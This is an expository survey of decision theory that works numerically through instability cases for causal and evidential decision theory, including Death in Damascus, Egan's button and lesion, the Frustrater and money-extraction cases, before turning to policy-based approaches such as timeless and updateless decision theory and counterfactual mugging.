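Death's look of surprise suggests Aleppo, so suppose that q, the man's credence that Death will be there, starts at 0.7. Staying is then worth 70 and fleeing 30, so he leans towards staying. But he thinks the book is right 99% of the time. Once he is 90% sure that he will stay, q falls to 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99, or about 0.11. Staying is now worth 11 and fleeing 89, so he leans towards fleeing. Once he is 90% sure that he will flee, the two values swap and staying looks better again.

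EDT avoids the oscillation because it already takes into account what each act would reveal. The man has a 1% chance of survival whichever city he chooses, so EDT is indifferent between them. If the journey itself makes him worse off, EDT prefers staying. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) analyses a version in which survival is worth 10 and fleeing subtracts 1.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
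|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

With the same 99% accuracy, EDT assigns a value of 0.1 to staying and −0.9 to fleeing, so it recommends staying. CDT still gives no stable recommendation, because fleeing looks better once the traveller is confident she will stay.

### Ratifiable options

Richard Jeffrey wanted agents to choose by the credences they will have at the end of deliberation, not by those they start with. His test is ratifiability. Writing k, as before, for a hypothesis about what depends causally on the choice, an option a is ratifiable if, for every alternative b,

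Σ C(k|a) × V(a and k) ≥ Σ C(k|a) × V(b and k)

Both sides use the agent's credences given that it has decided on a. In Newcomb's problem, someone who has decided to take one box expects to find it full, and would then do $1,000 better by taking both. One-boxing is therefore not ratifiable, while two-boxing is.

Neither city is ratifiable in Death in Damascus. William Harper suggested in 1986 that the man should toss a coin. If Death can't foresee how the coin will land, then once the man has decided to toss it, he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city and has no reason to change his mind. But Paul Weirich had already described a Death who notices when people randomise and hunts them down wherever they are. Tossing the coin is then fatal, so once the man has decided to toss it, he would do better to pick a city. None of his options is ratifiable, so a rule that permits only ratifiable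 options leaves him with no permissible choice.

### A button and a brain lesion

Death in Damascus embarrasses CDT less than it might, since both cities are bad and few people feel sure which is right. In 2007 Andy Egan published lopsided cases in which one option seems clearly wrong. In the Psychopath Button, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press such a button, and he very much wants to live. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, supplies numbers:

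| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −1,000 | 100 |
| Don't press | 0 | 0 |

If Paul's credence that he is a psychopath is s, then under CDT pressing is worth 100 − 1,100s, which is positive whenever s is below 1 in 11. Paul starts at 5%, so pressing is worth 45. But if he were sure he would press, s would be 90% and pressing would be worth −890.

In the Murder Lesion, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. A hit is worth 10 to her, a miss −10 and not shooting 0. She is a trained shot and thinks she would hit him. She also knows that a brain lesion causes both murder attempts and shaky hands, so most people who shoot have the lesion and miss. At first she doubts that she will shoot, and therefore that she has the lesion, so CDT favours shooting. Egan thought it plainly irrational for Paul to press or Mary to shoot. He thought CDT goes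 wrong because it endorses acts that the agent confidently expects to cause the worse outcome.

Ratifiability does not support Egan's verdict. If Paul has decided not to press, his credence that he is a psychopath returns to 5% and pressing looks better, so neither option passes the test. *Would You Press a Button that Kills All Psychopaths?* (2014), an essay in a student philosophy journal, describes how one of Egan's examples refuted the first ratifiability rule and a further example was raised against its "lexical" successor.

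Many causalists distrust the intuition itself. Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, lists Williamson, Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce among the writers unconvinced by the alleged counterexamples. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that Egan's cases add nothing to whatever argument Newcomb's problem already provides against CDT. This seems too quick, because a two-boxer can say that taking both boxes is better whatever the predictor did, whereas pressing is better only if Paul is not a psychopath.

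MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, explains the intuition differently. He holds that a rational choice should take into account one's uncertainty about which decision theory is right. Suppose the amounts at stake can be compared across theories. Pressing gains Paul 45 by CDT's initial calculation but loses him 890 by EDT's, so a credence of only 5% in EDT is enough to make him hold back. In the smoking case from the previous section, EDT favours abstaining by 14 and CDT favours smoking by 10. Someone who is 60% confident in CDT should therefore smoke but not press. This makes sense of people's common reactions to the two cases, though it gives no reason to think that CDT is right about the button.

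### Deliberating until nothing changes

Brian Skyrms had meanwhile treated instability as a process of repeated deliberation. The agent calculates the expected utility of each option, raises its credence that it will take whichever looks best, revises its credences about the world accordingly, and calculates again. It stops at an equilibrium, where another round would change nothing. There, every option the agent still thinks it might take has the same expected utility.

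The man in Damascus reaches equilibrium when he thinks he is equally likely to stay or flee, which gives each city an expected value of 50. Paul reaches equilibrium when his credence that he is a psychopath is 1 in 11. If that credence is 5% supposing he won't press and 90% supposing he will, he must be about 5% confident that he will press.

Philosophers disagree about what the equilibrium is for. Arntzenius (2008) argues that an ideally rational person is always in equilibrium, and that the process merely helps us see that such a state exists. He also equates the agent's credences about its acts with a mixed act, so that being 5% confident of pressing amounts to pressing with a probability of 5%. Joyce (2012) argues that the agent should go through the process because one must use all freely available information that bears on a decision before deciding, and deliberation supplies such information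 until it reaches equilibrium. He holds that the agent should then simply pick one of the tied options.

This improves on telling Paul to press, but a tie still permits pressing, and Egan's readers felt that pressing is wrong. Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, accepts that an agent in Paul's position should end in a state of indecision. A causalist who agrees has to explain away the feeling that one option is better, perhaps as a reaction to the thought of dying.

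In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Armendt (2019) thinks that CDT needs no such additions. His "Simple Response" is that CDT applies to the agent's current credences, not its initial ones. CDT endorses shooting when Mary thinks she lacks the lesion, and endorses holding fire once her inclination to shoot has convinced her that she has it. Egan judged the first endorsement by Mary's later beliefs. His intuition comes from deliberating for one step, and he gives no reason to stop there. If Mary keeps deliberating, she will notice that her reluctance to shoot is evidence that she lacks the lesion after all.

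Armendt does not require anyone to reach equilibrium either. Thinking takes time, and the calculation can be very hard when the payoffs are uneven. A person who recognizes this kind of problem can follow a rule of thumb and just pick an option. His reply refutes the objection that people who follow CDT must act on beliefs they have abandoned. But it also implies that whether Mary may shoot depends on when she happens to stop thinking.

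Simon Huttegger revived Ellery Eells's tickle defence with a model in which an evidentialist learns about her own beliefs and desires as she deliberates, until her act is no longer evidence about the world. In Newcomb's problem she always ends up taking both boxes, as CDT recommends. Khan applies the model to the version of Death in Damascus in which fleeing lowers the traveller's payoff by 1. Let w be her credence that Death is in Aleppo if she stays, and z her credence that he is there if she flees. EDT values staying at 10w and fleeing at 9 − 10z, so staying is better when w + z is more than 0.9. Khan assumes, plausibly, that w and z move towards each other at the same rate, so their sum never changes and the traveller becomes certain of doing whatever EDT favoured at the outset. If Death is 99% accurate, a causalist who deliberates to equilibrium remains undecided, with a credence of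 about 45% that she will flee. The tickle defence therefore doesn't reconcile EDT and CDT in this case, unless deliberation happens to follow a very particular path.

### Paying for a coin

In 2014 Arif Ahmed added a coin to the case of the man in Damascus. Death can't predict how the coin will land or that the man will use it. Heads sends him to Damascus and tails to Aleppo, so using the coin gives him an even chance of survival.

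Ahmed thinks the man should obviously use the coin, and pay for it if he has to. But by CDT's formula, the coin is worth 50 whatever the man believes, while the two cities are worth 100q and 100(1 − q). At least one city is therefore worth 50 or more, so a causalist will never pay for the coin. Deliberating to equilibrium doesn't change this, since it ends in a three-way tie. An evidentialist who thinks Death is 99% accurate values each city at 1 and the coin at 50. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares take this counterexample to show that CDT considers too few kinds of dependence, and offer functional decision theory instead.

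Solomon defends indifference between picking a city and tossing the coin. If the man picks Aleppo, his chance of dying is already either 1 or 0, depending on what the book lists, and he doesn't know which. The coin replaces that unknown chance with one half, which is better if the chance was 1 and worse if it was 0. At equilibrium he thinks these equally likely. The arithmetic is right, but the man also knows that nearly everyone who picks a city dies, so once he picks one he will expect to die too. One could dismiss that as bad news about something he can't affect, as two-boxers do in Newcomb's problem. But their best argument, that one act does better in every state, doesn't apply here, because neither city beats the coin in every state.

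### The Frustrater

Jack Spencer and Ian Wells (2019) made the safe option safer still. An agent may take box A, box B or an envelope that contains $40. The boxes hold $100 between them, and a reliable predictor called the Frustrater has divided it so as to thwart the agent:

| | Forecast: A | Forecast: B | Forecast: envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
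| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

The amounts for A and B add up to $100 in every column, so U(A) + U(B) = 100 whatever the agent's credences. At least one box therefore has an expected utility of $50 or more, and CDT never recommends the envelope. Deliberation makes matters worse, because leaning towards the envelope suggests that each box holds $50. The boxes then look better than the envelope, and the agent's credence that it will take the envelope drops to zero. Yet people who take a box nearly always get nothing.

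Spencer and Wells argue for taking the envelope by asking causalists why they aren't rich. Borchert (2023), in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, thinks this argument works better here than in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxers can answer that one-boxers had more money available to them. In the Frustrater, box-takers typically choose among $0, $100 and $40, and envelope-takers among $50, $50 and $40. Both sets of options total $140, so a lack of available money can't explain why box-takers end up poorer.

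Borchert nevertheless defends CDT by arguing that the agent should not have precise credences about the forecast. He borrows an example from Scott Sturgeon. A box contains some coloured balls, and you know only that three are blue and that one of the blue balls has a red spot. If you draw a blue ball, the probability that it has a spot is 1/3, but the probability that an arbitrary ball has a spot is unknown. Similarly, the agent may know from the Frustrater's record how often it is right about people who take box A, without knowing what it has forecast this time. CDT needs a probability for the forecast, so without one it gives no verdict, and therefore does not give a wrong verdict.

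Whatever credences the agent has, one of the boxes beats the envelope, but neither box beats it on all credences. This need not count against the envelope, since a cautious bet can be sensible even though, in each state, some riskier bet would have paid more. Borchert admits that silence leaves CDT incomplete, and suggests adding a rule for imprecise credences. Under one such rule, the agent compares the lowest expected utility that each option has across all the credences the evidence allows, and chooses the option for which this is highest. This rule can favour the envelope, and it still favours both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but it sometimes leads people to refuse free information. A causalist who adopts this solution must also give up deliberating to equilibrium, which depends on precise credences about one's own acts.

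Solomon's defence is that the envelope appeals to people because it is safe. Buchak's theory, which the first section mentioned, can express this. It starts with the utility of an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. For an agent averse to risk, r(p) is less than p. Solomon uses r(p) = p². If the agent's credences are 0.25 that the Frustrater forecast A, 0.25 that it forecast B and 0.5 that it forecast the envelope, each box is worth

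50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = 31.25

which is less than the envelope's 40. The same attitude to risk lowers the value of pressing Paul's button from 45 to about −7. Solomon leaves open whether such aversion is rational. If it is, causalists can adopt Buchak's theory; if not, they can dismiss the intuition about the envelope as they dismiss the Allais preferences. Either way, he concludes, the case poses no new problem.

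The defence works in the original case, but it depends on the sums of money. If the two boxes hold $200 between them, an agent with r(p) = p² always values at least one of them at $50 or more, and never takes the envelope. Borchert and Spencer's *Newcomb, Frustrated* finds the envelope no less attractive in that version, since the predictor frustrates box-takers just as reliably. Greater aversion to risk would restore the verdict in favour of the envelope, but a large enough sum in the boxes would overturn it again.

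### Two Rooms

Spencer wanted an argument that did not rest on intuitions about the Frustrater, so he imagined an agent who must enter one of two rooms. In Room #1 she gets $35. In Room #2 she faces the Frustrater, who has already predicted what she would do there.

A decision *guarantees* an amount if the agent knows that some particular option in it would yield that amount. It *forces* an amount if she knows that every option would. Spencer's argument then runs:

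1. A rational agent always strictly prefers a decision that guarantees some amount to one that forces a smaller amount. Spencer calls this the Guaranteed Principle.
2. Room #2 guarantees $40, because the envelope is there, and Room #1 forces $35. So a rational agent strictly prefers Room #2.
3. If CDT is true, a rational agent is one who knows that she always follows CDT. So if CDT is true, such an agent strictly prefers Room #2.
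4. But an agent who knows that she always follows CDT strictly prefers Room #1.
5. So CDT is false.

The Guaranteed Principle rests on the idea that extra options can't make a decision worse for someone who will choose well among them. The principle would fail for someone who expected to choose badly, so Spencer restricts it to perfectly rational agents. He also assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about money, that her utilities are bounded and will not change, and that she will not lose information.

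The fourth step follows from CDT's treatment of future choices. Before she enters either room, the agent predicts her own choice in Room #2 as she would predict anyone else's. She knows she would take a box and the Frustrater would probably have foreseen which. If its predictions are almost perfect, entering Room #2 is worth about $0. Spencer shows that the argument also works with a less reliable Frustrater. Suppose her credence is 0.4 that A holds the $100, 0.4 that B does and 0.2 that they hold $50 each, and she has a 20% chance of picking the full box when there is one. Then Room #2 is worth 0.4 × 20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = $26, which is still less than $35.

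Spencer thinks she is right to choose Room #1, given how she would behave in Room #2. Her mistake is being the kind of agent who would behave that way.

A causalist could avoid the conclusion by letting her choose a whole plan at the start. Either "enter Room #2 and take A" or "enter Room #2 and take B" must have an expected utility of at least $50, so she would go in. Spencer replies that nobody has such an option, because at the door she can only choose a room. Gerard Rothfus has since proposed a version of CDT based on plans.

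Solomon answers that a risk-averse causalist would take the envelope, and can therefore enter Room #2 expecting $40. This holds if she is sure she would take it, but Solomon also combines risk aversion with deliberation to equilibrium. If the Frustrater is right 90% of the time, his agent is then indifferent between all three options and about 85% confident of taking the envelope, so she has a 13% chance of leaving Room #2 with nothing. With r(p) = p², the room is worth about $30 to her, and she too would choose the $35. Risk aversion therefore answers Spencer only if it makes the agent confident enough that she will take the envelope.

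### Boxes for a dollar

In the Frustrater, a causalist only misses a gain. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a purchase in which a causalist loses money on average. A buyer may purchase one of two boxes for $1, or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and both think the prediction is 75% likely to be correct.

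Whichever box the buyer takes, it has a 25% chance of containing $3. Paying $1 for it loses him 25 cents on average, so under EDT he should walk away. But he knows that the seller filled at least one box, so his credences that each box is full add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 0.5 or more. Under CDT, the expected gain from buying that box is at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = 50 cents, so he buys it. As soon as he has paid, he believes it is probably empty. None of his three options is ratifiable, not even walking away, because a buyer who has decided to walk away expects both boxes to be full.

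Now suppose the seller will make the offer on Tuesday, but on Monday he proposes to cancel it for 20 cents. The buyer knows that he would buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so under CDT he should pay. He then loses 20 cents for certain, although he could have kept his money by refusing both offers.

Both scenarios assume that the buyer can't randomise in a way that the seller fails to foresee. The second also assumes that he can't commit on Monday to refusing on Tuesday. The seller's exact accuracy matters less than these assumptions. A seller who is right only 55% of the time can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3 and still profit, and most people are at least that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more rounds against humans than it lost. They add that anyone who knows the code of a deterministic computer program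 can predict it perfectly. Tossing an unpredictable coin would help the buyer, but CDT never strictly favours doing so, and the seller can empty the boxes if she sees him toss one.

Risk aversion may not protect the buyer either. If his risk function is r(p) = p², a box with a 50% chance of containing $3 is worth −$1 + 0.25 × $3 = −$0.25 to him, so he may decline it. But a seller who predicts correctly 90% of the time can put in $5 instead. At least one box then looks worth 25 cents more than its price, although the seller pays out 50 cents on average.

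Oesterheld and Conitzer call the first scenario a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT. A causalist can still object that the "expected loss" of 25 cents is calculated with evidential probabilities, which CDT rejects. That reply was reasonable for two-boxers, who could say they had taken all the money available, but it is harder to accept from someone who keeps paying when he is free to leave.

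### When a sure loss is no proof

The sure loss of 20 cents looks more damning than a loss on average, but Spencer, a critic of CDT, doubts that such losses prove anything. He uses a case of Ahmed's in which an agent may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box containing $10. The opaque box holds $50 if a reliable predictor predicted that she would take it alone, and a debt of $50 if it predicted that she would take both. After choosing, but before looking inside, she must bet either that the predictor was right, risking $75 to win $25, or that it was wrong, risking $25 to win $75.

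| | Opaque box: +$50 | Opaque box: −$50 |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $75 | −$125 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $135 | −$65 |

A causalist knows that she will bet "right", as any sensible person would if the predictor is 90% reliable. If she thinks the opaque box is equally likely to hold the money or the debt, taking it alone is worth −$25 and taking both boxes is worth −$15. So she takes both, bets "right" and is certain to lose $15, although she could have guaranteed herself a $25 win. Spencer thinks neither choice is irrational. He compares the agent at the two moments to two players in a prisoner's dilemma, each choosing sensibly from her own point of view.

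He adds that no such conflict excuses the causalist in Two Rooms. If she thinks the $100 is equally likely to be in either box, she values every plan that goes through Room #2 at $40 or more, both before and after she enters it, compared with $35 for Room #1. He therefore rests his case on the Guaranteed Principle instead of on exploitation.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also accept that some changes of mind over time are harmless. A causalist would pay to commit herself to one-boxing before a predictor examines her, but afterwards she takes both boxes because she can no longer influence their contents. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's own scenario, the buyer loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday. They think this makes the buyer's inconsistency much more serious. Someone who agrees with Spencer about sure losses can set aside the Monday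 offer, but still has to deal with the boxes for a dollar, which involve a single choice.

### Keeping both boxes and the envelope

Many philosophers want to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and the envelope in the Frustrater. CDT recommends only the first choice and EDT only the second, so several of these philosophers have built theories that recommend both. Borchert and Spencer combine the two problems to test these theories. The agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40, or may pay $20 for the envelope. One predictor divides $200 between the boxes as the Frustrater would, with $100 in each if it foresees that the agent will end up with the envelope. A second predictor adds $40 to the envelope and to each box if it foresees that the agent will pay.

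Paying for the envelope resembles one-boxing, since it is good news but can only cost the agent $20, and the boxes resemble those in the Frustrater. Someone who favours both boxes in Newcomb's problem and the envelope in the Frustrater should therefore take the envelope without paying. With perfect predictors, EDT values a box at $0, the free envelope at $40 and paying for the envelope at $60. For CDT, paying is $20 worse than taking the envelope for free, and the better box is at least $60 better than it.

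Some theorists, including MacAskill and, in his later work, Nozick, have been sympathetic to averaging the values that EDT and CDT assign to each option. No weighting ranks the free envelope first. If EDT has more than half the weight, paying averages higher than the envelope, and otherwise one of the boxes does. J. Dmitri Gallow's theory, which compares options in pairs according to how good the news of choosing each would be, favours a box. Spencer had also published a theory designed to keep both verdicts, but it implies that the agent should pay the $20, and he and Borchert count that against it.

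## Choosing a policy before seeing the evidence

Spencer's causalist would go into Room #2 if she could choose a policy at the door, meaning a rule that gives an action for every observation she might make. Some decision theorists think an agent should reason as if it could make such a choice. On their view, it should work out which policy would have been best to choose in advance, then take the action that policy gives for its current situation.

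Usually this comes to the same thing as choosing the best action at the time. Let C(x) be the agent's initial credence that it will observe x, and f(x) the action that policy f assigns to x. Then

EU(f) = Σ C(x) × EU(f(x), given x)

If the outcome after each observation depends only on the action taken there, the agent can maximise each term separately, and the best policy consists of the actions that will look best once the observation is made. For example, a walker gains nothing by deciding whether to take an umbrella before looking out of the window. The two methods can lead to different actions when the policy influences which observations the agent makes, or when the payoff after one observation depends on what the agent would have done after another.

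### The hitchhiker

Derek Parfit published the best-known case of the first kind in 1984. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) retells it with two perfectly selfish people in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One is dying of thirst in a desert when the other drives up. The driver, who reads faces extremely well, offers to take the man to town if he will withdraw $100 from a cash machine there and hand it over. The man says yes, but he knows that once he is in town he will have no reason to pay. The driver can see this and leaves him to die.

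Suppose the man values his life at $1,000,000 and the driver judges people correctly 99% of the time. On average, a policy of paying is worth 0.99 × $999,900 = $989,901, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. But once the man has reached town, he is safe whether or not he pays, so under CDT refusing is worth $100 more than paying. Refusing is also better under EDT, because he already knows he was rescued and paying would give him no further evidence of it.

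Two-boxers say that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. That is harder to say of the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, who just wants $100 and doesn't care how his passengers reason.

### Boxes with glass sides

Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) applies the same idea to Newcomb's problem by making both boxes transparent. The predictor, whom writers on LessWrong call Omega, still decides in advance whether to put $1,000,000 in the second box, but the agent sees the result before choosing. Omega therefore has to forecast what the agent would do on seeing a full box, an empty box or both. In one version, Omega fills the box if it forecasts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. In Drescher's own version, as Yudkowsky reports it, Omega fills the box only if the agent would leave the $1,000 behind whether the box looked full or empty. With an error rate of 1%,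 the policies average:

| Policy | Omega asks only about a full box | Omega asks about both |
|---|---|---|
| One box if full, both if empty | $990,010 | $10,990 |
| Always one box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Always both boxes | $11,000 | $11,000 |

The first figure is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, and "always both" comes to 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 under either rule. The best policy under Drescher's rule is stranger, because it sometimes requires an agent who sees an empty box to leave the $1,000 beside it and get nothing.

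An agent who can see the million is certain that it is there, whatever the agent does next. EDT and CDT therefore both value one box at $1,000,000 and two at $1,001,000. If the box is empty, both theories again favour taking the extra $1,000. Followers of either theory therefore always take both boxes and average $11,000. Lewis had argued that only causalists face the complaint about riches, because the promise of a reward for an act makes the act good news. Here the agent sees whether the reward is there before acting, so the act brings no news and evidentialists end up poor as well.

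Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, holds that taking both boxes is still the rational choice because it guarantees $1,000 more. He accepts that most people who choose rationally will leave with $1,000. This is the two-boxer's old reply, and it is as strong here as it was before. Among people who see a full box, those who take both do better, but people disposed to take both rarely see one.

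### The driver who forgets

In 1997 Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described a problem in which the plan and the later choice seem to conflict even though it involves no predictor. A driver is on a highway at night. The first exit leads to a dangerous area (a payoff of 0), and the second leads home (a payoff of 4). If he passes both, he will find a motel (a payoff of 1). The exits look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

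Always exiting gets him 0 and always continuing gets him 1. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he expects

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

which is greatest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. So he does best by randomising. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, point out that a single agent who never forgets anything has no strict reason to do this.

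He is certain to reach the first exit and has a 2/3 chance of reaching the second. When he is at an exit, one way of counting therefore gives him a credence of 3/5 that it is the first. (Philosophers call this thirding, after its answer to a related puzzle about a sleeper who forgets having been woken.) If he is a causalist, he assumes that he will follow the plan at the other exit. Continuing is then worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6 and exiting is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

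Suppose instead that he takes whatever he decides now to settle what he does at both exits. If he keeps the credence of 3/5, he values a probability p at

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

which is greatest at p = 1/3. He has learned nothing that he didn't expect to learn, and yet he wants to change a plan he had just found to be optimal.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) illustrates the difference between EDT and CDT with a driver who had planned to exit every time and now considers continuing. Under EDT, continuing here means continuing at both exits, so he overshoots his home. Under CDT, he can continue this once and still take the next exit. Tewolde and colleagues pair CDT with thirding, and EDT with a rule that leaves the initial probabilities of whole journeys unchanged. With either pairing, a driver who has adopted the best plan has no incentive to leave it. The trouble here therefore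 comes from combining a decision theory with the wrong way of assigning credences about where one is. Someone who chooses a policy at the start doesn't need such credences.

He may instead need a lot of computing time. For an agent that remembers everything, a computer can find the best policy in time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding the best policy for agents that forget is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

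### Counterfactual mugging

The hitchhiker who pays is alive, and people who leave the $1,000 beside a full glass box are rich. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Vladimir Nesov (2009) described a case in which the person who pays gets nothing in return. Omega, which never lies, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, that the coin landed tails, and that it would like $100 from you. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided it predicted that you would pay after tails. You hadn't heard of the arrangement until now and will never meet Omega again.

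Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Omega doesn't have to be perfect. If it is right with probability a about payers and refusers alike, payers average $5,000a − $50 and refusers $5,000(1 − a), so paying is the better policy whenever a is above 0.505. But once the coin has landed tails, paying simply costs $100. As LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains, people who follow CDT or EDT will refuse at that point, although they would have seen the value of agreeing if someone had asked them beforehand.

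According to a comment on Nesov's post, Joshua Von Korff had devised much the same problem by 2007, when the philosopher Kenny Easwaran wrote about it. The general proposal to evaluate policies is older. A passage quoted on Timelines Wiki credits David Gauthier with advocating it in 1994 and describes a procedure of Christopher Meacham's (2010) as similar to Dai's. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) trace to Gauthier and Meacham the question of what an agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, possibly hypothetical, point. In Nesov's problem that point has to be hypothetical, because the agent never had a chance to make a plan.

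### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky had a theory that covered the hitchhiker but not the mugging. He explains it in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Someone who already knows exactly how both were set up can still learn what the second shows by seeing 56,088 on the first, although neither affects the other. A causal graph, whose arrows show direct influences, can't represent this connection if it contains only physical events. Yudkowsky adds a node for the unknown result of the calculation, with an arrow to each display.

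Timeless decision theory (TDT) treats the agent's own decision as the result of a calculation. To evaluate an action a, the agent sets the node for its calculation to a and works out what follows wherever that calculation, or an accurate prediction of it, occurs:

T(a) = Σ P(o, if this calculation yields a) × U(o)

In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the node to the forecast, so a TDT agent takes one box. In the smoking case, the agent smokes because no arrow runs from the node to the gene. Yudkowsky (2010) sets out the theory at length in *Timeless Decision Theory* and says in the abstract that it also supports mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

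The graph also suggests why TDT has the hitchhiker pay but not the victim of the mugging. The driver's judgment depends on the node, so if the man's calculation had yielded "refuse", the driver would have left him in the desert. Refusing therefore still comes out far worse than paying, even once he is safely in town. In the mugging, the agent has seen the coin land tails and takes that result as given, because the coin does not depend on the node. No output of the agent's calculation can then bring in $10,000.

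Yudkowsky disagreed with this refusal. In a July 2009 post, he called paying the only reflectively consistent answer. An answer is reflectively consistent if an agent that expected many such problems would not want to reprogram itself to give a different one. He wanted an agent that knew how the coin had landed to decide and act as if it did not know, but he had no general procedure that would make it do so.

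### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai supplied one within a month. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm S. S receives an input X, which contains all the agent's memories and sensory data, and must return an output. The world is a program that runs S, and S may be unsure which of several programs the world is. For each possible output, S works out how all of these programs would run if it returned that output on X. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility, weighting the programs by its initial credences and never ruling one out because of what it has seen.

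Dai models the mugging as a short program with one branch for each result of the coin toss. The agent starts with $100. If S returns "pay" when asked, the agent finishes with nothing on one branch and $10,100 on the other, an average of $5,050. If S returns "refuse", it finishes with $100 on both. The theory therefore recommends paying. In the words of *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), "You're all your copies at once", so learning which branch you are on doesn't change what you should do.

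An agent that chooses its policy in advance can still learn from experience, as Dai shows. Someone draws balls from an urn that holds five red and five white ones, and before each draw S has to state the probability that the ball will be red. Better forecasts score more. The best policy is to give the proportion of red balls left, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. An agent that follows this policy behaves just like one that updates its credences. The two behave differently only in problems like the mugging, where the agent's response to one observation affects what it gets after another.

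Dai left two problems open. The first is how S should form beliefs about what its outputs logically imply, which Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" would handle. The second is how to translate the agent's preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

In February 2010, Dai found a third problem, a mistake in the procedure itself. In his example, Omega copies you and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy picks A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they pick different letters and nothing otherwise.

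The copy numbered 1 considers what would follow if S returned A on input 1. If S would then also return A on input 2, then by symmetry returning B on input 1 would mean returning B on input 2, and either choice earns nothing. If S would instead return B on input 2, then by symmetry returning B on input 1 would mean returning A on input 2, and either choice earns $10. The choices tie in both cases, so the copy may as well return A. The other copy reasons the same way and also returns A, so they get nothing.

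The first version of updateless decision theory (UDT) had been choosing a single output for a single input. Dai's correction, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy first. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states it as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here f is a mapping from inputs to outputs, E is a complete history of how the world programs might run, and M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to that history if it implements f. The agent finds the mapping f* with the highest value and returns f*(X). The copies have four mappings to consider:

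| Output on 1 | Output on 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

The middle two rows tie, but both copies run the same program, so they break the tie the same way. If they pick the second row, the first copy returns A and the second returns B.

This counterexample refutes Dai's procedure for carrying out the original idea, but not the idea itself. Dai had assumed that picking the best output for each input would produce the best policy. The correction works only for copies with the same program and the same preferences. Two agents built differently might break the tie in opposite ways and both choose A. Agents that each try to fix a policy before the others do can end up in commitment races, which are covered in a later section.

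### Should you pay?

The argument for paying in Nesov's case goes roughly like this:

1. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 more than a policy of refusing.
2. So it would have been rational, before the toss, to want to be disposed to pay.
3. If it is rational to want to be disposed to do something in a certain situation, it is rational to do it when that situation arises.
4. So it is rational to pay.

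Nesov himself gave the obvious reply that the coin has already landed. You will never see the $10,000, and nothing you do now will benefit anyone but Omega. The calculation uses only money that you actually receive or lose, so it leaves out any concern you may have for how things would have gone if the coin had landed heads. Nesov also stipulated that the coin lands the same way in nearly all parallel universes, to rule out the suggestion that you might be helping versions of yourself in them.

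The same complaint is weaker in the hitchhiker's case, even though the hitchhiker has also been rescued already. If the driver never makes a mistake, everyone who reaches town pays, so nobody does better by refusing. But even an infallible Omega will ask refusers for $100 after tails, and they will end up $100 richer than the payers. Paying Omega is the better policy only if one averages over a possibility the agent knows did not happen. The Bomb case, in the next section, raises a similar worry with higher stakes.

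A symmetrical version of the mugging removes the advantage of refusing. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. People who always pay get $9,900 for certain, and people who always refuse get nothing. This is a good reason to pay, but it may not be a reason to be updateless. The two requests are alike, so paying now is strong evidence that you would have paid after the other result, and an ordinary evidentialist could pay for that reason.

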